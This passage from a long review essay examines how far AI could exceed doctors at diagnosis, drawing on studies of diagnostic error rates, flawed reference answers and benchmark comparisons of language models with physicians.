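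Real care is usually more forgiving, because a failed treatment or a test result that makes no sense often reveals the mistake while there is still time to correct it. The calculation also assumes that the evidence allows at least 99% accuracy on each decision. If it allowed only 95%, the doctor would already be at the limit and there would be no advantage to compound.

### Choosing the evidence

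Doctors choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, as well as interpreting the results, and these choices determine how accurate a diagnosis can be. The data-processing inequality limits what anyone can conclude from the evidence already collected, but it doesn't limit how well someone can choose what to collect next.

In the earlier example, where 70% of patients had disease A and 30% had its look-alike B, a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% raised the ceiling on accuracy from 70% to 90%. Now suppose a doctor can order only one test and picks one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 70%. Of 100 patients, 58 test positive, and 49 of those have disease A. Of the 42 who test negative, 21 have each disease. The doctor can diagnose at most 49 + 21 = 70 patients correctly, the same as with no test. Two doctors who reason flawlessly from their results can therefore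 differ in accuracy by 20 percentage points because one ordered the less accurate test.

The choice of question matters even more when there are many possible diseases. If 1,000 are equally likely, questions that each rule out half of the remaining diseases will find the right one in about ten steps, while asking about one disease at a time takes about 500 on average. Real tests don't divide diseases so neatly, but choosing the next question still takes reasoning. Choosing well also depends on having thought of the right diseases, so considering a wide range of them helps here too.

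King and Nori note that an AI system with no limit on spending might order every possible test, whatever the cost, discomfort or delay. They therefore put a price on each test in their experiment. A doctor with an unlimited budget could also learn more about a patient, so only a comparison at similar cost and risk can show whether the AI or the doctor chooses tests better.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, extends the argument from choosing tests to inventing them. He writes that we should ask "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" This applies the economic concept of marginal return, the gain from a little more of something, to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei rejects both the idea that a superintelligence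 would solve everything within days and the idea that shortages of data would leave it with little to add.

He concedes that five things can hold intelligence back:

- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better.
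- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some actions and slow down others, including clinical trials.
- Physical laws are absolute.

These concessions cover most of what Kelly said about experiments on living bodies. Amodei differs from Kelly mainly in thinking that, over time, intelligence can help scientists build the missing instrument, replace a slow animal experiment with a quick one in a dish, or run better trials. He rejects the view that AI can analyse data but not improve it. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments, has robots or people carry them out, and invents new ways to measure things.

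Amodei estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers, partly because the same few people often make several of them and partly because many could have been made sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to realise that it could edit genes.

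These are one person's estimates, and they may be too optimistic because they were made in hindsight. Bacteria have many peculiarities, and in the 1980s nothing marked this one as important. But even a much smaller acceleration would matter to patients if it produced better tests.

A new test raises the limit on diagnostic accuracy for everyone who uses it. If an AI system invented a cheap blood test that reliably distinguished disease A from disease B, a doctor who ordered the test would gain as much from it as an AI system. So Amodei could be right that more intelligence would make diagnosis far more accurate, even if AI systems were hardly better than doctors at interpreting the same results.

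### Where the two views conflict

Both sides can agree that a diagnosis has a fixed answer and that limited evidence restricts what anyone can conclude. They disagree about whether doctors already use most of the available evidence. Sotala and Yudkowsky give general reasons to doubt that people use evidence that fully. Hinton, like King and Nori, points to the limits of what one doctor can know. Hinton's example also conflicts with the claim that more data brings only weaker associations, at least for rare diseases.

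Gwern could accept all of the sceptics' premises and still deny that the gain would be small, as long as doctors are near the ceiling but not at it. Amodei accepts that evidence is scarce now but expects intelligence to make it less scarce. If studies showed that doctors extract nearly everything from the charts they have, Sotala's and Yudkowsky's doubts would no longer apply to diagnosis, but a reasoner who ordered or invented better tests could still be far more accurate than doctors.

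How far AI could surpass doctors therefore depends on several factual claims. The view that doctors are far below the limit needs at least some of them to be true:

- Doctors often miss diagnoses that the evidence in front of them already supported.
- AI systems make far fewer errors than good doctors on the same cases, even when the doctors have their usual books, software and colleagues.
- Scans, heart tracings and records contain useful information that no doctor currently reads.
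- Accuracy keeps improving as a reasoner learns from many more patients than any doctor could see, especially for rare diseases.
- Known chemistry or existing records could reveal many dangerous drug interactions that reference works do not list.
- Doctors often fail to catch early mistakes, so that small differences in accuracy compound over a patient's care.
- A better choice of questions and tests would make diagnoses much more accurate without adding much cost or risk.

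## How often doctors are wrong, why, and how errors are established

Studies of diagnostic error can help to settle whether doctors err mainly because they lack evidence or because they overlook evidence they have, but researchers disagree about what to count. The US National Academy of Medicine defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's problem, or to communicate it to the patient. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of 21 English general practices, counts only missed opportunities to make a diagnosis from the evidence available to the doctor. A doctor who reasoned perfectly would therefore still make errors, but only by the Academy's definition.

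### How many diagnoses are wrong

The best-known figure comes from *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. The researchers multiplied the number of Americans who get each of 15 dangerous diseases by the share of cases that doctors miss or diagnose late, and then by the share of those errors that do serious harm. For example, Americans have about 952,000 strokes a year. Doctors miss about 17.5% of them, or 166,000, and about 94,000 of those patients die or become permanently disabled.

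Adding the less common vascular diseases, infections and cancers brought the total to 603,000. Earlier clinical studies had attributed 75.8% of the serious harm from misdiagnosis to these three groups, so the researchers divided 603,000 by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

*How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023) examines the weak points of this calculation. The estimate of harm per error came from only five studies, which together covered 1,216 errors and 374 deaths or permanent disabilities. In two of the five, doctors had to recall an error, and people tend to remember disasters. Two others selected patients whose records already showed signs of trouble. The fifth relied on voluntary reports and probably understated the harm. The calculation also assumes that missing a secondary illness is as dangerous as missing the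 main one. Counting only main diagnoses lowers the total to 549,000, which Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues think is closer to the truth. They add that a death soon after an error may have had another cause.

For the gap to the ceiling, the share of cases that doctors miss is more informative than the number of people harmed. It varies enormously between diseases in the figures that Newman-Toker and colleagues used:

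| Disease | US cases a year | Missed or diagnosed late |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% |
| Aortic aneurysm or dissection | 96,000 | 35.6% |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% |

The last row doesn't show that doctors reason badly about spinal abscesses, because even a perfect reasoner might send many of these patients home after the first visit. An abscess can begin as back pain, which millions of people have, but only 14,000 Americans a year have an abscess. Doctors could catch nearly all of them by scanning everyone with a sore back, but that would be very expensive and produce many false alarms. The table leaves out false alarms, so it shows only part of the doctors' accuracy.

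Doctors now miss few heart attacks, which shows how low the error rate can go. In *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, Newman-Toker (2025) credits new tests, standard procedures for chest pain, and quality targets with financial incentives. The tests increased the accuracy doctors could reach, and the procedures brought ordinary doctors closer to it, so we can't infer from this success how much doctors would have improved through better reasoning alone. Whether doctors catch a stroke still depends heavily on its symptoms. Emergency doctors miss a stroke about 14 times as often when it causes dizziness as when it causes weakness.

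Auerbach and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of 2,428 patients at 29 American hospitals who had died or gone to intensive care. Two trained doctors looked for diagnostic errors in each case. According to a summary by Brigham and Women's Hospital, *New Research Identifies High Rates and Common Causes of Diagnostic Errors* (2024), they found errors in 550 cases, or 23%, and judged that an error had contributed to 121 of the 1,863 deaths. Axios reported in *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024) that the errors harmed 436 patients. Auerbach's team warned that these rates do not apply to hospital patients in general, because everyone in the sample had fared badly.

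Two studies of ordinary medical wards found lower rates. *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (Dalal, Plombon and colleagues) estimated that harmful errors affected 7.2% of general-medicine patients at a Boston hospital. The rate was 28.5% among patients who moved to intensive care and 5.7% among those without warning signs. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error, harmful or not, in 52 of 347 patients in Switzerland, or 15%.

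Both studies depended on reviewers' judgement of what counted as an error. The two Swiss reviewers at first agreed on only 18 cases of error and disagreed about 48 others. After discussion with senior colleagues, 32 of those 48 were also classed as errors. The reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.43 in the Swiss study and 0.52 in Boston. Somewhat stricter or more lenient reviewers could therefore have reported a quite different error rate.

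Records also omit many mistakes. If a doctor never asked about a symptom, the chart may not show that the patient had it. Newman-Toker describes research at two hospitals where following patients up, partly by telephone, revealed 18 times as many harmful diagnostic errors as reviewing selected charts. He also cites a trial in which doctors misdiagnosed more than 90% of patients with the most common form of positional vertigo, a harmless inner-ear disorder. A doctor can usually detect it in about a minute by laying the patient back with the head turned and watching the eyes.

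Newman-Toker reports a measured error rate of roughly 4% to 10% across hospital wards, emergency departments and primary care, while experts have guessed 10% to 15%. Doctors are therefore probably right in about nine cases out of ten, though a large share of those cases are easy.

### What autopsies add

An autopsy can reveal a disease that no doctor suspected. But doctors tend to request one when a death puzzles them, which makes errors look more common than they are. In *Changes in Rates of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time* (2003), Shojania and colleagues reviewed 53 sets of autopsies and found a median major error rate of 23.5%. They then used differences between hospitals to estimate the effect of this selection. A modern American hospital could expect to find major errors in about 24% of autopsies if it autopsied 5% of the patients who died there, and in about 8% if it autopsied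 all of them.

Even that lower figure is probably too high for patients in general, because it covers only people who died, and a wrong diagnosis makes death more likely. It is also a poor measure of doctors' reasoning, because a pathologist who opens the body has evidence that the treating doctor never had. Only some of the errors could have been avoided with the findings available while the patient was alive.

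Research on children suggests that doctors' accuracy depends heavily on the evidence available to them. *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* compares doctors' diagnoses with post-mortem findings for 881 children under five in a network of sites in Africa and South Asia. The two differed in 39.5% of cases. Major errors were common for deaths from meningitis or encephalitis (63%) and much rarer for malaria (13%), which a cheap blood test can detect. Birth defects, many of which a doctor can see, had the lowest rate, at 3%. The same health services treated all these children, so differences in doctors' skill are unlikely to explain most of this pattern.

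### Errors that better thinking could remove

*Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005) is the classic attempt to separate bad reasoning from bad luck. Graber, Franklin and Gordon investigated 100 errors and sorted the causes into three categories. Cognitive faults are failures of the doctor's knowledge, data-gathering or reasoning. System faults include lost test results and poor communication between teams. No-fault errors occur when the disease caused no noticeable symptoms or looked so atypical that nobody could reasonably have recognised it.

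Cognitive faults contributed to 74 of the 100 cases and system faults to 65. Seven cases involved neither, so 46 involved both, 28 involved cognitive faults alone, and 19 involved system faults alone. The most common single fault was premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering alternatives. Lack of knowledge rarely contributed.

Suppose that doctors misdiagnose ten patients in every 100 and that Graber's proportions apply to them. Flawless reasoning would then prevent about three of the ten errors, or about seven if it could also prevent those in which both reasoning and the system had failed. Accuracy would rise from 90% to somewhere between 93% and 97%. This is a rough estimate of how much flawless reasoning could help, and it is probably too high. Graber and colleagues found their cases through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, and people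 are more likely to report an error when somebody did something wrong. A reviewer who knows the outcome may also see clues that were far from obvious at the time.

Marx and colleagues recorded the causes in more detail, using a list of points at which diagnosis can fail. Each error had an average of 6.7 contributing causes. In 40 of the 52 patients with an error, doctors had failed to consider the right diagnosis or considered it late. In 31 they had failed to order a necessary test or delayed it, and in 26 they had given too much weight to a competing diagnosis.

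One of their patients had a history of extensive blood clots in the veins, and the doctors had paused the patient's blood thinner before a bowel procedure. Three days later the patient had sharp chest pain and falling oxygen levels, then breathlessness and a fever. The doctors suspected pneumonia, and when a chest X-ray showed no sign of it, they decided to wait. The patient then collapsed, and a scan found clots in both lungs. Sudden chest pain in someone with a history of clots and no blood thinner is a textbook reason to suspect clots in the lungs. The doctors knew all of this before the collapse, and the scan that would have settled the question was available.

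This case also shows why it is hard to separate reasoning from evidence. Better reasoning would have led to the scan, but someone judging only the final answer might blame insufficient evidence, because the X-ray and the chart could not prove that there were clots. Errors in testing can also cause errors in reasoning. Jeffrey Schnipper, the senior author of Auerbach's study, says in Brigham and Women's Hospital's summary that a wrong or misread test distorts the doctors' next assessment of the patient.

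Newman-Toker's classification in *A unified conceptual model for diagnostic errors* (2014) fits the idea of a ceiling better than Graber's. It separates wrong diagnoses from faults in the diagnostic process. He calls an error preventable if the work-up was substandard, reducible if the work-up was acceptable but less than ideal, and unavoidable if it was ideal. Unavoidable error is close to irreducible error, except that an ideal work-up includes ordering the right tests.

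Nobody seems to have used such a scheme to measure what share of all wrong diagnoses is unavoidable. Dalal and colleagues judged about 85% of harmful errors preventable, but they defined an error as a missed opportunity, which excluded cases where doctors did everything right and still got the wrong answer, so their figure doesn't imply that only 15% of wrong diagnoses are unavoidable.

Newman-Toker proposes counting a death as preventable only once some change in practice has been shown to prevent deaths like it. By that standard, attempts to improve clinical reasoning have had modest success so far. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a trial in which teaching medical students to stop and question their first impression failed to reduce their errors. Reasoning errors may be common yet very hard to train out of people, which is one reason to expect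 more from AI.

### What several doctors get from the same evidence

Researchers can pool doctors' opinions to measure the gap between a typical doctor's answer and what the evidence supports, without asking anyone whether an error was avoidable. If several doctors read the same case separately and their combined answer is better than a typical individual's, the evidence must have supported the better answer.

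Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) compared individual diagnoses with pooled ones in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians*. The 1,572 cases came from an online platform where doctors and medical students read a written case and submit a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Individuals had the right disease among their first three answers 62.5% of the time. Merging the lists of nine people with a simple rule raised this to 85.6%. Groups of non-specialists also did better than individual specialists did on cases in their own field.

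The ceiling for these cases must therefore be at least 85.6%, and the average participant was at least 23 percentage points below it. Most participants were still in training, though, and had no patient to question or colleague to consult, so the gap is probably smaller for an experienced doctor on a hospital ward. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people extract nearly all the useful information in a case.

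Pooling diagnoses works because people make different mistakes. If three doctors each choose correctly between two diseases 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the same patients mislead all three, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single doctor.

Real mistakes fall between these extremes. Amoei and colleagues describe a software engineering experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program were each run on a million test inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs were harder for everybody. Patients who are hard to diagnose probably have the same effect on doctors, so the highest achievable accuracy is at least that of a group of doctors and may be higher. When nine doctors all miss a disease, the evidence may have been insufficient,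 or they may share a blind spot that a different reasoner would lack. *Framing diagnostic error* notes that agreement between clinicians can hide an error, which may be discovered only when someone complains.

### Patients whom nobody can diagnose

Some patients remain undiagnosed after years of tests and specialist opinions. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of American research hospitals, accepts such patients and investigates them again with a wide range of methods, including genome sequencing. *Effect of Genetic Diagnosis on Patients with Previously Undiagnosed Disease* (Splinter et al., 2018) reports the network's early results. Of the 382 patients who completed the evaluation, 132 (35%) received a diagnosis.

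How the network solved these cases favours the sceptics. Sequencing produced 98 of the 132 diagnoses. Clinical review alone produced only 15, or about 4% of all the cases that earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. The network also described 31 new syndromes, which doctors could not have identified from the medical literature because no one had described them before.

Sometimes the data needed for a diagnosis had been in the patient's file for years. About a third of the patients whom the network accepted had already had their exome (the protein-coding part of the genome) sequenced. In *Systematic reanalysis of clinical exome data yields additional diagnoses*, Wenger and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the existing data of 40 patients whose exomes had given no answer, and diagnosed four. At the time of the original laboratory reports, the research linking the faulty gene to the patient's symptoms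 was weak, hard to find or nonexistent.

A reader with perfect recall would have found the obscure papers. When nobody had yet connected a gene with a disease, a cleverer reader might have suspected the mutation, but confirming the suspicion usually requires a second patient or a laboratory experiment. These patients were selected because good doctors had already failed to diagnose them, so we can't infer much from their cases about common diseases. But the cases do show that in part of medicine, a lack of evidence limits even experts with ample time.

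### When the reference answer is wrong

Every error rate depends on a reference answer, and for many diseases that answer is a pathologist's opinion of tissue viewed under a microscope. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 pathologists examine slides from a set of 240 breast biopsies. Their diagnoses matched an expert panel's 75% of the time overall, 96% of the time for invasive cancer, and only 48% of the time for atypia, a condition in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

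The study deliberately included many difficult slides, so pathologists do better in everyday work. *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care* gives older estimates of 2% to 5% for error rates in radiology and pathology. The three experts who set the study's reference answers all agreed on only 75% of the slides before discussing them. Their individual diagnoses differed from the panel's final verdict about 10% of the time, and the test would have counted those differences as errors.

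Exam questions have clearer answers, but some are also faulty. MedQA is a set of questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam, and AI developers have used it for years to test their systems. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Saab and colleagues at Google had doctors check its test questions. The doctors judged 7.4% unfit because the question lacked necessary information, the official answer was wrong, or more than one answer was defensible. Above about 93%, a higher score on the uncorrected test may therefore mean that a system has learned the examiners' mistakes.

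Agreement also depends on how researchers define it. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), specialists rated possible actions, such as starting an antibiotic, in 100 real consultations. The paper reports 95.5% agreement on which actions were appropriate, but it counts ratings up to two points apart as agreement. In *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinical reviewers judged, yes or no, whether a mistake planted in an AI's answer would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The pairs agreed in 81 of 117 cases (69%).

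When some of a test's reference answers are wrong, even a perfect reasoner can't get full marks. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, each with two possible diagnoses, and the reference answer is wrong in 100 of them. A reasoner that gives the true diagnosis every time matches the reference in 900 cases, so it scores 90%, and no improvement in reasoning could raise that score.

Two doctors could both be truly right in 900 cases. The first makes mistakes unrelated to the faulty answers, so this doctor gets 810 of the 900 cases with correct reference answers right, and earns another 10 marks by giving the same wrong answers as the reference. The second trained in the same tradition as the people who wrote the answers, and makes the same 100 mistakes they did.

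| Reasoner | True accuracy | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 100% | 90% |
| Doctor with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Doctor who shares the panel's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

The perfect reasoner still beats the first doctor, but by 8 points instead of 10, and it appears to make a little over half as many errors as that doctor when in fact it makes none. It loses to the second doctor. Real doctors probably resemble a mixture of the two, because they tend to misread the same slides and scans that a panel misreads. Marking by human experts can therefore make a superhuman diagnostician look merely good, or even worse than the people it surpasses. This risk is greatest where doctors are least reliable, which is also where better reasoning could help most.

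A reference answer that does not rest on anyone's opinion avoids this problem. Newman-Toker favours counting the people who left hospital with a harmless diagnosis and soon returned with a dangerous disease, then checking whether there were more of them than chance would produce. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* applies a similar idea to patients admitted with emergencies. Of 122,289 people with a stroke, 9.7% had made an earlier emergency visit at which doctors might have missed it. The researchers subtracted 4.0 percentage points to account for visits made for unrelated reasons, which left 5.7%.

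That is about a third of the 17.5% that Newman-Toker and colleagues used for stroke, partly because it leaves out patients whose doctors corrected the mistake before sending them home. It also doesn't show whether the stroke was recognisable at the first visit. But a machine that sent fewer of these people home would score better on this measure, even if every doctor on a panel had agreed that they were well.

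## AI and doctors on the same cases

When an AI system is right more often than a doctor given the same evidence about the same patients, the doctor falls short of the best score that evidence allows by at least the difference between their scores, unless luck or faulty reference answers account for some of it. A tie is harder to interpret, because both may have reached the best possible score or both may be missing the same things.

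### Seventy-six emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024, with two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) in internal medicine. The cases came from 76 randomly selected patients in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and the physicians read the text of each patient's record as it stood at three stages: at triage, when staff first judge how urgent a case is; after an emergency doctor had seen the patient; and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

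At each stage they could list up to five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians marked the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The table shows the share of patients for whom the list scored 4 or 5, meaning that it contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
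| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician shrank from 11.8 percentage points at triage to 2.7 at admission, or from nine patients to two. A sceptic could conclude that doctors nearly match the model once they have the examination findings and test results, so a cleverer reasoner mostly reaches the same diagnosis sooner. More evidence helped more than better reasoning did, since the better physician gained about 24 points between the two stages, twice the model's lead at triage.

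o1's lead over the physicians was largest at triage, when the least information was available. Missing information does not fully explain why the physicians did worse there, because o1 read the same notes. o1 even did better with the triage notes alone than either physician did once they also had the emergency doctor's assessment. For some patients, then, the triage notes already pointed to a diagnosis that experienced doctors did not list.

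The evidence for the first interpretation is weaker because it depends on one physician. The model's lead over the other physician rose from 17.1 points to 19.8, then fell to 11.9. By the time patients were admitted, their records presumably also included the treating doctors' suspected diagnoses, which would bring the model's and the physicians' answers closer together.

The marking was also imprecise, as the two raters gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. Many of their disagreements may have been between neighbouring marks such as 4 and 5, which would not affect the table, but a lead of two patients could easily come from a few debatable marks. The lead of nine patients is harder to explain that way. The raters could hardly have favoured the model, because when asked whether a human or an AI had written each list, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for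 94%.

Allowing five diagnoses rewards a broad list, even if the correct diagnosis isn't first. In a separate experiment with 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview, an early version of the model, listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases but ranked it first in only 52%. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), reported similar results for 79 emergency patients. The version published in *Science* does not use the word "superhuman".

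### A test with no room left and one with plenty

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview two sets of written cases that other researchers had already used to test doctors and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Six were diagnostic vignettes, short descriptions of a patient's history, examination and test results. Nobody had ever published them, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The other five described a patient and asked what to do next, and a panel of 25 experts had agreed how to mark them. These are the median scores:

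| | Six diagnostic vignettes | Five management cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

GPT-4 and o1-preview did not differ significantly on the vignettes, but GPT-4 was already within 8 points of the maximum, so we can't infer from this result whether o1-preview reasons better. On the management cases, GPT-4 fell 58 points short of the maximum, and o1-preview scored 47 points higher than GPT-4.

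The management scores have a different weakness. Decisions about what to do next have less definite answers than diagnoses do. A score of 34% means that doctors mentioned about a third of what the panel wanted to see, not that two thirds of patients would have received the wrong treatment. A thorough writer scores higher than a busy doctor who writes down only the essentials.

Another experiment suggests that presentation matters a lot. On teaching cases, o1-preview earned a perfect mark for setting out its reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But at triage, it did not identify significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses in those cases than attending physicians or doctors in training did.

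### Making the reasoner ask

In all these experiments, someone else had gathered the evidence. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test for Microsoft in which the doctor or AI system has to gather it. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and reduced each to a two- or three-sentence opening. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to one final diagnosis.

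A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file. It reveals findings only in response to specific requests and refuses vague ones such as "blood work". When someone orders a test that isn't in the original article, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied "not available", from which people could tell they were on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies thought eight might be problematic, but after discussion they decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

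A second language model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. Answers that would lead to largely the same treatment count as correct. Doctors also marked 112 of the diagnoses, and the judge's marks differed from theirs on five, four of which the doctors thought it had marked too strictly. The total cost is $300 for each visit plus the price of every test, taken from an American health system's price list.

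Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

One patient in the October 2026 version of the research, published in *Science*, had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, reports that GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague combination of causes. When the same model was used for all five roles, the system linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit.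 It suggested scurvy, and a vitamin C test confirmed the diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The five-part system asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and solved the case for $795. In both cases the information was available to anyone who asked, so the limit on accuracy was high and the difficulty was knowing what to ask.

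In the 2025 results, doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case and diagnosed 19.9% correctly, while MAI-DxO at one setting spent $2,396 and diagnosed 79.9% correctly. The system's advantage therefore did not come from ordering every possible test. Running several panels side by side raised its accuracy to 85.5% but tripled the cost.

### How the comparator changes the margin

The 19.9% came from 21 doctors, mostly family doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not consult books, search engines or colleagues, mainly because a search could have turned up the published answer. The best doctor scored 41%. In the later study in *Science*, doctors could consult reference materials. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that those doctors diagnosed 36.1% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 83.2% for the system. On a second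 set of cases, made from 325 emergency department records, the doctors diagnosed 46.8% correctly and the system 80.3%.

None of these doctors were specialists, although in practice specialists or a whole team would handle most of the journal cases. The doctors' level of expertise can change the result. In *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, Long, Wang and Yang (2026) found that their AI system was more accurate than doctors in training but less accurate than consultants on the same 74 hip cases.

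| Cases | AI system | Human comparator | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 | 85.5% | Generalists without aids, 19.9% | 65.6 |
| Journal cases, 2025 | 85.5% | Best of those generalists, 41% | 44.5 |
| Journal cases, 2026 | 83.2% | Generalists with reference materials, 36.1% | 47.1 |
| Emergency records, 2026 | 80.3% | Generalists, 46.8% | 33.5 |
| Hip disease, 2026 | 85.1% | Doctors in training, 73.5% | 11.6 |
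| Hip disease, 2026 | 85.1% | Consultants, 94.6% | −9.5 |

An expert panel set the reference answers for the hip cases, so the consultants may have scored slightly higher because they thought as the panel did. Even so, Long and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that an AI that outperforms doctors in general also outperforms specialists in the relevant field.

Nori and colleagues ask whether a fair test compares AI with one physician or a hospital full of them. The answer depends on the claim. Patients first take their symptoms to generalists, so a lead over generalists matters in practice. To show that intelligence could add a lot to what medicine as a whole can do, researchers would have to test the system against specialists who can confer. In the experiment by Barnett and colleagues, merging nine people's lists added 23 points to the average individual's score, so a team might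 well close a large part of the 47-point gap, though only a very good team would close all of it.

### Cases that everybody missed

Comparing several AI systems on the same cases can show where they all fail. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, used 150 invented patients whose conditions roughly matched those common in Polish clinics. A language model played the patient and answered questions from a fixed set of facts. Five AI systems interviewed all 150 patients, and eight doctors interviewed 30 each. These are the rates of top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first diagnosis was correct:

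| | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctorina, a medical product | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% |
| Doctors | 57.0% |

All five systems missed the same eight of the 150 cases. For seven of those eight, every doctor who saw the case missed it too. If the systems' mistakes had been unrelated, multiplying their error rates gives about a one in 1,000 chance that all five would miss a given case, so they would most likely have missed none of the 150 together. Each case had one or two doctors, so if the doctors' mistakes had been unrelated to the systems', we would expect the doctors to have missed about two of the eight rather than seven.

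Those eight cases don't establish a limit on diagnosing real patients, even if their facts don't settle the diagnosis and no reasoner could do better than guess. The patients were invented, so no biopsy or later illness can show what they had. The correct diagnosis is the one the case's author intended and two other clinicians approved. Those clinicians knew the intended diagnosis when they checked it, so their approval shows that it fits the facts, but not that someone starting from the facts would arrive at it.

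Other results from the study suggest that many of the errors were of this ambiguous kind. Doctorina missed the intended diagnosis in 27 cases, but in 23 its answer matched an alternative that the case's authors had listed as acceptable. An unusual form of a disease could also mislead models and doctors alike, because language models learn from much the same text and doctors from much the same textbooks.

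One way to find out would be to give the complete facts of the eight cases to specialists who don't know the answers. If most of them named the reference diagnosis, the AI systems and doctors must have asked the wrong questions or reasoned badly. If the specialists agreed on a different disease, the reference diagnosis would be suspect. If they disagreed with each other, the facts would probably be insufficient for a diagnosis.

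Even if all eight cases are unsolvable, the implied limit is 142 out of 150, or 94.7%, which is about 13 percentage points above the best system's score and 38 above the doctors'. The true ceiling could be lower, because some of the correct answers on the other 142 cases may have been lucky guesses.

Six of the paper's nine authors work for Doctorina's developer, A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, which has an interest in these results. Doctorina's development lead decided which two of four test runs counted, and the main result comes from the run with fewer technical failures. The other run gave almost the same lead over the doctors, 23.7 points instead of 25.0. However, the reviewers could see whose answers they were marking, and the doctors worked through 30 cases in about six hours without reference materials. The shared failures are less open to suspicion of bias because they don't make the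 product look better.

### Whether newer models are still improving

Accuracy rose quickly across earlier generations of models. Brodeur and colleagues found that on 70 of the journal cases, GPT-4 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, and o1-preview did so 88.6% of the time. On Microsoft's test, which requires a single final answer, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and the later o3 scored 78.6%.

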